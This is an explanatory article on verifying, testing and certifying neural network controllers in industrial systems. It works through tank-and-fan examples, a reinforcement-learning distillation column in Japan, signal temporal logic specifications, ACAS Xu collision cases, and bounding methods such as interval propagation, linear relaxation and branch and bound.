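# Verifying, Testing and Certifying Neural Network Controllers in Industrial Systems

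## Neural networks as controllers, and what it means to verify one

A neural network controller is a trained neural network whose output is a command to a physical system. The command can be a valve opening, a fan speed, the torque at a robot's joint, or a plan that the system follows. Control engineers call the physical system the plant, whether it is a distillation column or a single motor, and they use the same word for the equations that model it. The standard way to control a plant is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which dates from 1922 and computes each command from the gap between a measured value and its target. Engineers often add advanced process control on top of PID loops, which uses a mathematical model to predict the plant's response and adjusts the targets accordingly.

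Engineers turn to neural networks where these methods work poorly or need too much computation. However, a network's rules come from training rather than from an engineer, and they take the form of thousands of numbers with no individual meaning. A small change in the input, caused by an attacker or a noisy sensor, can also produce an unexpected output. Anyone who wants to use a network to control equipment that can injure people therefore has to find some other way of showing that it is safe.

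### The feedback loop

A controller and its plant form a closed loop: each command changes the state that the controller reads next. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (2025), a review from the European particle physics laboratory, write the loop as three equations. For a plant whose behaviour does not itself change over time, they come to this:

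xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)  (the plant)

yₜ = h(xₜ)  (the sensors)

uₜ = N(rₜ, yₜ)  (the controller)

Here xₜ is the state of the plant at step t (its temperatures, levels and speeds), uₜ is the command, yₜ is the measurement and rₜ is the target. If the sensors measure the whole state and the target is fixed, the last line simplifies to uₜ = N(xₜ).

A digital controller acts in steps, although the plant it controls moves continuously. At each step, the controller takes a reading, computes a command, and holds that command until the next reading. This is called sample-and-hold, and the length of the hold matters as much as the controller does.

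A tank of liquid gains 3 degrees a minute from the process around it, and a fan with settings from 0 to 10 removes half a degree a minute for each unit. The controller reads the temperature once a minute. If xₜ is the temperature at minute t and uₜ is the fan setting, then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + 3 − 0.5uₜ. The controller leaves the fan off below 30 degrees, adds one unit per degree from 30 to 40, and keeps the fan at 10 above that. A tank that starts at 50 degrees cools by 2 degrees a minute until it reaches 38, then goes to 37, then 36.5, and settles at 36, where the fan removes the same 3 degrees a minute that the process adds.

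With the same controller and tank but a reading only every ten minutes, the temperature never settles. At 37 degrees the controller sets the fan to 7, which removes 35 degrees over the ten-minute hold while the tank gains 30, so the tank drops to 32. At 32 degrees it sets the fan to 2, and the tank climbs to 52. Full speed then brings the tank back to 32, and the cycle repeats forever. A temperature limit also applies between readings, so a safety argument has to cover the whole of each hold.

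### What the network computes

The fan rule is already a neural network, if a tiny one. Most of the networks in this field use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. Two of them give the fan rule exactly:

u = ReLU(x − 30) − ReLU(x − 40)

A larger network stacks the same operation in layers. With two hidden layers it is

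N(x) = W₃ · ReLU(W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the matrices W hold the weights, the vectors b hold the biases, and training sets both. Such a network is feedforward: signals pass through it in one direction and it keeps no memory from one step to the next. Recurrent networks do keep a memory, and Fink and colleagues leave them out of their review because the internal cycles make them much harder to verify.

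For any fixed pattern of on and off ReLUs, the whole network is a single linear formula. The fan network has three such pieces: one flat below 30 degrees, one sloped from 30 to 40, and one flat above 40. Verification tools rely heavily on this structure, but the number of pieces can be very large. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, so 100 ReLUs allow about 10³⁰. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) reports the same obstacle in methods that compute a network's outputs exactly, where the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

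A neural network can also replace f as a learned model of the plant, or estimate a parameter from sensor signals, as CERN's networks for radiation monitors do. An error in a learned plant model can invalidate a proof about the loop even when the controller has no fault, and a bad estimate can give a sound controller wrong information. A network's output moves the equipment directly only when the network is the controller.

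### Where such controllers come from

Many neural network controllers begin as copies of model predictive control (MPC), a method that solves an optimisation problem for every command. From the present state, MPC searches for the sequence of commands over the next H steps that

minimises Σ cost(xₖ, uₖ), for k = 0 to H − 1,

subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), with every state and every command inside its allowed range.

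The controller applies the first command of the sequence, takes a new reading and solves the problem again. Safety limits are part of the problem, so a solution respects them to the extent that the model f is accurate. The drawback is that the controller has to finish a demanding optimisation before each command is due.

Approximate MPC does that work in advance. Engineers solve the problem for a large number of states, record the best command for each, and train a network to reproduce the pairs. CERN has tried this for regulating a cooling tower. The guarantee does not carry over to the network, because training only makes the error small on average over the recorded states. At a state that was not recorded, the network may violate a limit that MPC respects everywhere.

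In reinforcement learning, a program tries commands, usually in a simulator, receives a score for the results, and adjusts the controller to raise the total score over time. Because the program doesn't need a teacher to copy, this method suits tasks for which nobody has a good controller to begin with. However, any error in the simulator or omission in the score carries over into the controller.

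Neural networks are attractive as controllers because they need little memory and a fixed amount of computation. Suppose a controller reads six quantities. A table of precomputed commands with 50 grid values for each quantity would need 50⁶ entries, more than 15 billion. A network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons and one output has 2,951 weights and biases, and computes every command in about 2,850 multiplications, whatever the state. An optimiser, by contrast, may take far longer in some states than in others.

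Fink and colleagues add that a network can learn from existing or simulated data, without an explicit physical model. But a controller that learns in a simulator still depends on a model of the plant, during training rather than operation.

### A learned controller in a chemical plant

At Yokkaichi in Japan, a distillation column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators used to adjust two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and sudden rain could upset the balance. PID and advanced process control had both failed to automate the job.

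Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, and JSR, the plant's owner, reported that a reinforcement-learning controller had run the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The controller learned on a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design information. The team then compared its proposed commands with live data and past operating data, including data from periods when something had gone wrong, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the proposals. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations for six months before it took over and typed the ones they accepted into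 the control system.

A steadier version went into service in April 2022. On 30 March 2023, after the controller had run for almost a year, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's rubber business, was officially adopting it. At Yokogawa's 2026 users' conference, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the controller had been running in routine production for more than four years without problems traceable to the model. He also said it used about 40% less steam than manual control.

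Sakura told the conference that the AI model was never the only safety barrier. Rule-based limits always bounded the controller's commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (mechanisms that block an action unless certain conditions hold) stayed active. Operators could also switch the controller off at any time and go back to conventional control.

The human barrier may have been weaker than it sounds, because it is hard for operators to decide when to stop a controller if they cannot tell a good but unfamiliar move from a fault. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators telephoned him several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

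All these figures come from Yokogawa and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global coverage. They are good evidence that the column runs well under this arrangement, but much weaker evidence about the controller by itself, because limits and interlocks were always there to catch any mistake. The first trial also lasted only 840 hours, and a fault that occurs once in ten thousand hours could easily not appear in that time.

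FKDPP is also probably better described as a learned controller than as a neural network. The K stands for kernel, and *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020), which Yokogawa cites for its simulator experiments, uses kernel approximation, a different way of fitting a function to data. The safety question is much the same, because in both cases training has produced the rule that moves the valves. The networks at CERN are neural networks in the strict sense, but according to Fink and colleagues, the laboratory is still exploring the field.

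Yokogawa has since reported that several coordinated FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* dates the report to 29 October 2025). Engineers again trained the agents on a simulator, then connected them to the plant's existing safety functions. A detailed evaluation was still under way when Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* was published. In November 2026, Yokogawa announced a version of its CENTUM control system that supports AI control and includes AI functions as standard (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*).

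### Testing, verification and certification

The checks that Yokogawa and JSR describe at Yokkaichi are tests. Testing means running the controller on chosen inputs or scenarios and looking at the results. It can reveal a fault, but it cannot rule out faults in cases that nobody ran. Verification here means a mathematical argument that a property holds for every case in a stated set. Certification is an assessor's decision that the evidence, of whatever kind, satisfies a standard. The process industry's standard for safety systems does not yet address neural networks.

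The fan network shows how testing can go wrong. Require the fan to run at 10 whenever the temperature is between 40 and 60 degrees. Now add three neurons to the network:

u = ReLU(x − 30) − ReLU(x − 40) − 30 · [ReLU(x − 44.2) − 2 · ReLU(x − 44.5) + ReLU(x − 44.8)]

They create a narrow dip in the output, so the fan drops from 10 to 1 at 44.5 degrees. Testing every whole degree from 40 to 60 misses this error because all 21 outputs are correct.

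That requirement is a network property, a statement about the network alone: every input in a set X gives an output in a set Y. A closed-loop property is about how the state of the whole system behaves over time, for instance that a tank starting at 50 degrees or below never goes above 60. For the original fan network, with one reading a minute, a proof takes three lines:

- Below 30 degrees the tank gains 3 degrees in a minute, so it ends below 33.
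- Between 30 and 40 the next temperature is 0.5x + 18, which is at most 38.
- Above 40 the tank cools by 2 degrees.

Within each minute the temperature moves steadily in one direction, so it cannot exceed the limit between readings either. The tank's temperature in fact never goes above 50.

If the incoming heat doubles to 6 degrees a minute, the fan can't keep up, because at full speed it removes only 5. A tank that starts at 50 degrees then passes 60 after ten minutes. The network property still holds because the network has not changed, but the closed-loop property fails. Any proof about a closed loop holds for the equations, and for the real tank only as far as the equations describe it.

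Few real networks allow a three-line proof, so engineers use a program called a verifier and have to know how far to trust its answers. A verifier is sound if it never reports "safe" when the model is unsafe. The 21 whole-degree tests would be an unsound verifier, because they pass the network with the notch. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either answers "safe" or produces a counterexample, a concrete case that violates the property. Checking the ends of every linear piece of the fan network is complete, and on the notched version it would find the counterexample at 44.5 degrees. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "don't know" to every question is sound.

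"Don't know" is a common answer in practice because many fast verifiers work with an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains all the network's possible outputs and may contain others. For temperatures between 35 and 45 degrees, the original fan network outputs between 5 and 10. A quick calculation that bounds each neuron separately gives a range of 5 to 15 for the first and 0 to 5 for the second, so their difference is between 0 and 15. This range is too wide because it allows the first neuron to be at its lowest while the second is at its highest, which cannot happen at any temperature. It is enough to prove that the output never exceeds 20, but not that the fan always runs at 4 or more, although that is true.

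Splitting the range at 40 degrees shows that the fan never drops below 5, because the same calculation now gives 5 to 10 for the lower half and 5 to 15 for the upper half. Branch and bound, the systematic version of this splitting, regains completeness. Fink and colleagues write that it regains soundness, but the wide bounds were already sound. Splitting can also increase the running time exponentially.

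## Writing the safety requirement, and how it differs from testing an image classifier

Before anyone can prove that a controller is safe, someone has to define exactly what "safe" means for the plant. Fink and colleagues describe a workflow, which recent standards for machine learning recommend, that divides this work among three people. A functional safety engineer analyzes the risks and states the hazard. A control engineer turns the hazard into limits on measurable quantities. A formal methods specialist then encodes those limits in a language that a verification tool can read.

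### From a hazard to a formula

For the tank with the fan, the safety engineer might write that the liquid must not overheat. The control engineer turns this into "never above 60 degrees" and lists the conditions under which it has to hold, such as the highest starting temperature, the heat coming from the process and the time between readings. The formal-methods specialist then has to settle whether "never" includes the time between readings, whether it covers the next hour or the life of the plant, and whether the limit applies to the liquid or to the thermometer reading. If the thermometer can read 2 degrees low, a limit of 60 on the reading allows the liquid to reach 62.

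The three often have to repeat these steps, partly because they use different vocabularies. According to Fink and colleagues, control engineers think in terms of stability and convergence, while formal-methods specialists write in logic. Verification tools tend to support only the kinds of requirement common in the field they came from.

### Signal temporal logic and the safety margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a well-established language for requirements on signals that change over time, such as a temperature or a speed. It starts from simple comparisons such as x ≤ 60 and joins them with "and", "or" and "not". It also has operators that carry a time interval. "Always[0,120]" means at every moment of the next 120 minutes, and "eventually[0,20]" means at some moment in the next 20. Over two hours, the tank's requirement is

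always[0,120] (x ≤ 60)

The operators can be nested. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, list "eventually always" as the pattern for a system that has to settle down. For the tank,

eventually[0,20] always[0,60] (|x − 36| ≤ 1)

means that at some moment in the first 20 minutes the temperature is within a degree of 36 and stays there for the next hour.

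STL can also give each run a number, the safety margin, which is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it violated it. Researchers often call this number robustness, but it is not the same thing as the local robustness of an image classifier. The rules for computing it are short:

- At any moment, x ≤ 60 has a margin of 60 − x.
- "Always" takes the smallest margin in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
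- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

A run that peaks at 57 degrees therefore has a margin of 3, and a run that peaks at 62 has a margin of −2. A pass-or-fail result would be the same for a peak of 40 and a peak of 59.9. The margin shows which run came closer to failing, so it is useful to a program that searches for failures.

When a requirement combines quantities in different units, the units can distort the combined margin. Suppose the tank also has a pressure limit of 2 bar, and a run reaches 57 degrees and 1.9 bar. The two margins are 3 and 0.1, so the combined margin is 0.1, although both quantities are 5% below their limits. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the distortion.

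### The adaptive cruise control requirement

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify control systems, and one of its benchmarks is a network that controls the acceleration of a car following another car. As Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe it, the car in front suddenly brakes, and for the next 5 seconds the gap between the cars must not fall below

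safe gap = 10 + 1.4 × own speed

In metres and metres per second, this is a fixed 10 metres plus the distance that the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. In STL the requirement is

always[0,5] (x_lead − x_own − 10 − 1.4 · v_own ≥ 0)

The benchmark also sets ranges for the starting conditions. The lead car starts 90 to 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and the following car starts 10 to 11 metres along at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. The starting margin is smallest when the lead car is at 90 metres and the following car is at 11 metres, travelling at 30.2 metres per second. The gap is then 79 metres and the safe gap is 52.28 metres, which leaves a margin of 26.72 metres. Because "always" takes the smallest value in the time interval, no run from this start can have an overall margin above 26.72 metres.

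The benchmark's formula is stricter than a check for a collision, which is how Sasaki and colleagues introduce it. A car travelling at 30.2 metres per second violates the formula at a gap of 50 metres. The rule is reasonable because a car needs room to brake, but a reported violation is not evidence of a crash.

### When a network property is enough

The cruise control requirement is a closed-loop property, because the gap depends on how both cars move. Properties of the network alone are much easier to check, but checking a few sensible ones doesn't show that the requirement holds.

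An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, used 45 small networks to tell the aircraft when to turn. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) reports that the engineers who designed the software wrote nine network properties for it. One is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network will not advise "clear of conflict". But whether the two aircraft miss each other also depends on how the unmanned aircraft turns and what the network advises a second later.

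Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole control loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Their program usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back toward that path.

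*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) objects to network properties that a designer picks by hand without considering the loop, and calls for a more principled way to choose them. One way is to work backwards from the physics. The tank's next temperature is x + 3 − 0.5u, and this is at most 60 whenever

u ≥ 2(x − 57)

If a network satisfies this inequality for every temperature up to 60 degrees, a tank that begins a minute at or below 60 also ends it at or below 60, and so stays within its limit forever. Only this property of the network remains to be verified. Below 57 degrees any fan setting is safe, because the tank cannot gain more than 3 degrees before the next reading.

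The network with the notch at 44.5 degrees passes this check. It failed the earlier, hand-picked requirement that the fan run at 10 between 40 and 60 degrees, so relying on that requirement would have meant rejecting a controller that is safe in this tank.

A set of states that the system cannot leave, such as all temperatures up to 60 degrees here, is called an invariant. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) takes the same step for cruise control. It starts from a proven rule for which accelerations are safe in each state, then checks that the network chooses a safe one in every state inside the invariant. The result holds for a trip of any length. However, someone has to find the invariant first, and the resulting network property is often nonlinear. For example, a car's stopping distance grows with the square of its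 speed. Most network verifiers accept only linear constraints.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) reduces the problem for approximate MPC to bounding the network's error. The network's command must be within ε of the MPC's in every state, and the MPC allows for this error by planning with tighter limits. In the tank, an error of up to 0.4 in the fan setting shifts the next temperature by up to 0.2 degrees. These shifts add up, so a prediction ten minutes ahead has to stay at or below 58 degrees. Predictions further ahead need even tighter limits, and in extreme cases the MPC may have no plan that meets them.

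Fink and colleagues point out that such a reduction isn't always possible, for instance when a command has delayed consequences. In that case, the verifier has to analyze the control loop's behavior over time.

### How image classifiers differ

Many algorithms for checking neural networks come from research on image classifiers, where the usual question is whether a small change to a picture can change its label. Almost every part of this question is different for controllers.

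| | Image classifier | Neural network controller |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to cover | A small ball around one picture | The whole operating region |
| Size of the input | Hundreds or thousands of pixels | Usually a handful of physical quantities |
| Output | A label | Usually a continuous command |
| After an error | The next picture is unaffected | The error changes the next input |
| Right answer | No formal definition | Limits and equations from known physics |
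| Measure of success | Robust accuracy | Hazard rate |

Nobody can write down the set of all valid pictures, so specifications usually approximate it with small regions, or balls, around the training examples, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain. However, an engineer can describe the operating region of a tank directly, as a range for each quantity.

A method that bounds a classifier's scores over a set of pictures can also bound a controller's commands over a set of states. *Neural Network Verification in Control*, a tutorial (Everett, 2021), uses several bounding algorithms in this way. Splitting the input region is even more practical for controllers. Halving the range of each of the five inputs to the cruise control network gives 32 pieces, whereas halving the range of each pixel in a 28-by-28 picture gives about 10²³⁶. However, the feedback loop makes verification harder, because loose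 bounds on one command lead to loose bounds on the next state, and the looseness compounds over successive steps.

Passing a test does not mean the same thing for a controller as for an image classifier. A classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign is still locally robust if it gives that same wrong label for every change to the picture within the ball. Robust accuracy excludes this case by counting only the test pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. But it still measures only the share of correct answers, and we can infer little about a plant's safety from that.

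Suppose a controller gives the right command 99.9% of the time. At one decision a minute, it gets about 526 of its 525,600 decisions a year wrong. Suppose also that each mistake turns the fan off for a minute. The tank normally sits at 36 degrees and would need more than eight minutes without the fan to pass 60, so mistakes spread evenly over the year won't overheat it, but nine in a row will. That could well happen, because a network gives the same wrong command each time it reads the same state. This is why functional safety engineers count dangerous failures per hour.

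### Local robustness and the loop

Cordeiro and colleagues define local robustness as follows. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if, for every x,

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ

where ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier, the usual version is that the label stays the same throughout the ball.

A controller can be robust at every input and still be dangerous. A network that always sets the fan to 0 is robust, because no change to its input changes its output. But with the fan off, a tank that starts at 50 degrees passes 60 in less than four minutes.

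Checking small balls can also miss a fault in how the network receives its inputs. ACAS Xu measures the direction of the other aircraft as an angle from −π to π, and both ends mean "directly behind". In one of the collisions that Bak and Tran found, the angle jumped from one end to the other a few seconds before impact, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. They consider the jump a strong candidate for the root cause. The states before and after the jump are nearly the same physically but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a small ball around one doesn't contain the other.

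Local robustness isn't necessary for safety either. Consider a network that works like an ordinary thermostat:

u = 1000 · [ReLU(x − 45) − ReLU(x − 45.01)]

The network keeps the fan off at 45 degrees and runs it at full speed at 45.01. A change of a hundredth of a degree moves the command across its whole range, so the network fails any useful robustness check there. The tank is still safe if it starts at 50 degrees or below. From 45.01 degrees or below, it can reach at most 48.01 in a minute, and above 45.01 it cools, so it never passes 50.

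Even if the thermometer is wrong by 5 degrees in either direction, the fan runs at full speed whenever the true temperature is above 50.01, and the tank never passes 53.01. The loop tolerates this large sensor error even though a tiny one can sharply change the network's command. An engineer may still want smoother commands, because constant switching wears out a fan, but the specification should list that separately as a requirement about equipment life.

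### How a specification goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to leave out a hazard. Developers of aircraft collision avoidance systems often simulate many encounters and compare the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one scores very well on this measure. Bak and Tran warn that the measure can hide collisions the system causes, like the one where it turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path. Ruling these out takes a separate requirement.

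A specification can also cover the wrong operating region. When Bak and Tran could not prove ACAS Xu safe across its full range of speeds, they limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They could then prove safety for a version of the system that rounds the networks' inputs to a grid. They found a collision in the original system at 964.1 feet per second, a speed the proof does not cover.

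Time steps can also be too coarse to catch every collision. Bak and Tran's analysis checks for collisions once a second, but two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to cover the time between checks.

A system can satisfy a conditional requirement simply because the condition never occurs. Dokhanchi and colleagues give the example of a requirement that every request eventually gets a response. A model with no requests satisfies it, and the requests may be missing only because of a modelling error. Similarly, any controller meets the requirement "whenever the alarm sounds, the fan goes to full speed" in every test where the alarm stays silent.

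The cruise control benchmark has a similar weakness. Under the benchmark's own equations, a car that ignores the braking car in front and holds 30.2 metres per second is still about 15 metres outside the safe gap after 5 seconds, even from the least favourable start. It enters the safe gap in the seventh second and hits the lead car after a little more than ten seconds. A pass therefore shows that the network does not do much worse than holding its speed for 5 seconds. That is acceptable for comparing verification tools, the competition's purpose, but it would be a poor basis for approving a cruise controller.

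It is also easy to build a controller that is safe but useless. Teuber and colleagues note that a car that always brakes as hard as it can is safe, and a fan that always runs at full speed will keep the tank below 60 degrees. A safety requirement therefore needs a functional requirement next to it, such as keeping up with traffic or holding a temperature. For example, one property checked on CERN's cooling tower was whether the fan could reach a given range of speeds.

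Finally, the formula may not mean what its author intended. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to encode the requirement that a vehicle goes above 100 at some time in the first 30 seconds and stays there for 20 seconds. One person with a background in formal logic wrote

eventually[0,30] (v > 100 implies always[0,20] (v > 100))

This is true of every possible run. If the speed is at or below 100 at any moment in the first 30 seconds, "v > 100" is false at that moment. An implication with a false first half counts as true, so even a parked car passes. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, which satisfies the second half at the start. The correct version is eventually[0,30] always[0,20] (v > 100).

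Review by other people may not catch such errors. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether given STL specifications would guarantee that a team of robots won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, so they did well on valid ones but were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the team to lose. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Only 13 of the 62 rated themselves familiar with formal methods, so the result is weaker evidence about specialists, although participants who were familiar with them were particularly prone to overconfidence.

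Language models can help translate ordinary language into formulas, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that they make errors and need careful supervision. Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that checks formulas before they are used and flags any that are always true, can never be true, or contain parts that have no effect. It would catch the parked car but not a missing hazard or a speed range that is too narrow, because formulas with these faults are logically sound. Only someone who knows the plant can see what they leave out.

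## Proving properties of the network by itself

Some requirements concern only the network, such as "for every input in this range, the output is at most 2.5". To prove this example, a verifier needs the largest output the network can produce over that range, or an upper bound on it. Everett treats many questions about networks as versions of this optimisation problem. An exact answer can take too long to compute, so most tools start with a quick overestimate and tighten it only where necessary.

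A network with two neurons is enough to show how this works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The network meets the requirement y ≤ 2.5 because its output never exceeds 2, which it reaches whenever x₁ = 1. A few test runs would produce an output of 2, but they wouldn't rule out another input that gives 2.6.

### Interval propagation

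Interval propagation carries a range through the network one operation at a time. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. This puts y between 0 and 4, which is not enough to prove the requirement.

The calculation takes little more computation than running the network, and the range is sound. As with the fan network, the range is too wide because the method bounds each neuron separately, and here the two neurons can never both reach 2 at the same time. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer, and the final range can be too wide to be useful.

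### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron with straight lines, which preserve some of the connection to the inputs. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l, which is negative, and u, which is positive. A straight line drawn between the two ends of the ReLU's graph is never below the graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Any line αz with α from 0 to 1 stays on or below the graph. If z cannot change sign, the graph is already a straight line and the neuron needs no relaxation.

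In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so the upper line is 0.5z + 1. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives

y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2

The x₂ terms cancel and the bound is 3, which is better than 4 but still too high. The remaining error comes from the gap between each line and its neuron's output. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, each neuron outputs 1 but its line gives 1.5.

The CROWN family of tools extends this to deep networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the current version, α,β-CROWN, works backwards from the output. At each layer it replaces every neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the weight that follows, and then substitutes the formula for the layer before. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The tool also needs l and u for every neuron,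 which it can find by treating each neuron in turn as the output of a smaller network. One pass takes about as long as a backward pass in training.

The choice of α can make a bound much tighter. For temperatures between 35 and 45 degrees, interval propagation put the output of the fan network, ReLU(x − 30) − ReLU(x − 40), between 0 and 15. The first neuron is always on in this range, so it equals x − 30. The second has the upper line 0.5(x − 40) + 2.5, and subtracting this line from x − 30 shows that the output never falls below 5. Subtracting the lower line, α(x − 40), gives an upper bound of 15 with α = 0 and 10 with α = 1. The bounds of 5 and 10 are exact, and the calculation finds them without splitting the range. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α automatically, using the same kind of gradient calculation used to train networks.

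The method also works for other operations that have suitable linear bounds. Li and colleagues give such bounds for sines and for the product of two variables, among others. α,β-CROWN can therefore bound a formula that contains the plant's equations as well as the network.

### Exact encodings

Mixed-integer programming keeps the bend in the ReLU and gives each neuron a variable d that must be either 0 (off) or 1 (on). For a neuron whose input lies between −2 and 2, the constraints are

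h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2d, h ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

These constraints force h to equal z when d is 1 and 0 when d is 0. A general-purpose solver then searches for the largest y, which is exactly 2 in the example. Adding the last two constraints cancels d and gives 2h ≤ z + 2, which is the upper line from linear relaxation. Ignoring the on-off choice therefore turns the exact problem into the relaxation.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical search with arithmetic. An SMT solver looks for a counterexample, here an input for which y > 2.5. Suppose it first guesses that h₁ is off. Then y equals h₂, which is at most 2, so y cannot exceed 2.5 and the solver records that h₁ must be on. By the same reasoning, h₂ must be on. But with both on, y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. No cases remain, so there is no counterexample. In a larger network, a single recorded contradiction can rule out a huge number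 of on-off patterns.

Li and colleagues argue that both approaches usually scale poorly because they make little use of graphics processors (GPUs), which can carry out thousands of calculations in parallel. Their own tool competes with these approaches, but even α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It is easy to check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. SAT ReLU, a set of test problems made by turning logic puzzles into networks, shows why. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes how these problems are built for the yearly competition.

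The puzzles are instances of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Each puzzle has a list of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". The task is to choose values that make every clause true.

A simple way to build such a network is to write false as 0 and true as 1. The clause "a or b or not c" then becomes the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause neurons, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Inputs such as 0.5 could get around this, so a second output adds up

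ReLU(a) − 2 · ReLU(a − 0.5)

over all the variables. Each term is zero when its variable is 0 or 1, and positive in between.

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. In 2025, three tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables. A fourth, PyRAT, found all 50 counterexamples, each of which takes only one input, but completed only 9 of the 50 proofs, which have to rule out a counterexample among all inputs.

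### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines the quick bounds of linear relaxation with the case-splitting of the exact methods. If the bound for the whole problem is too loose, the verifier splits the problem, bounds each part, and keeps splitting only the parts it has not yet proved.

For the two-neuron network, the first split is on the sign of x₁ + x₂:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0, and y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 ≤ 2.
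- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ + x₂, and the bound on y is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This can still be as high as 3.

The second case needs another split, on the sign of x₁ − x₂:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0, and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

The bound is 2 in every case, which proves the requirement. The verifier ended with three final cases instead of four because the first branch needed no further split.

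A verifier can also split the range of an input. Cutting x₁ at 0 gives a bound of 4/3 for the lower half and 8/3 for the upper half. The upper bound of 8/3 is still too high, but cutting that half again at 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4, so three pieces are enough. Cutting x₂ at 0 instead gives 8/3 for both halves, so both need another cut, which makes four pieces. α,β-CROWN has a rule for choosing which input to split. It multiplies each input's coefficient in the linear bound by the width of that input's range, then splits the input with the largest result. The bound here was x₁ + 2, so x₂ has a coefficient of zero and the rule correctly selects x₁.

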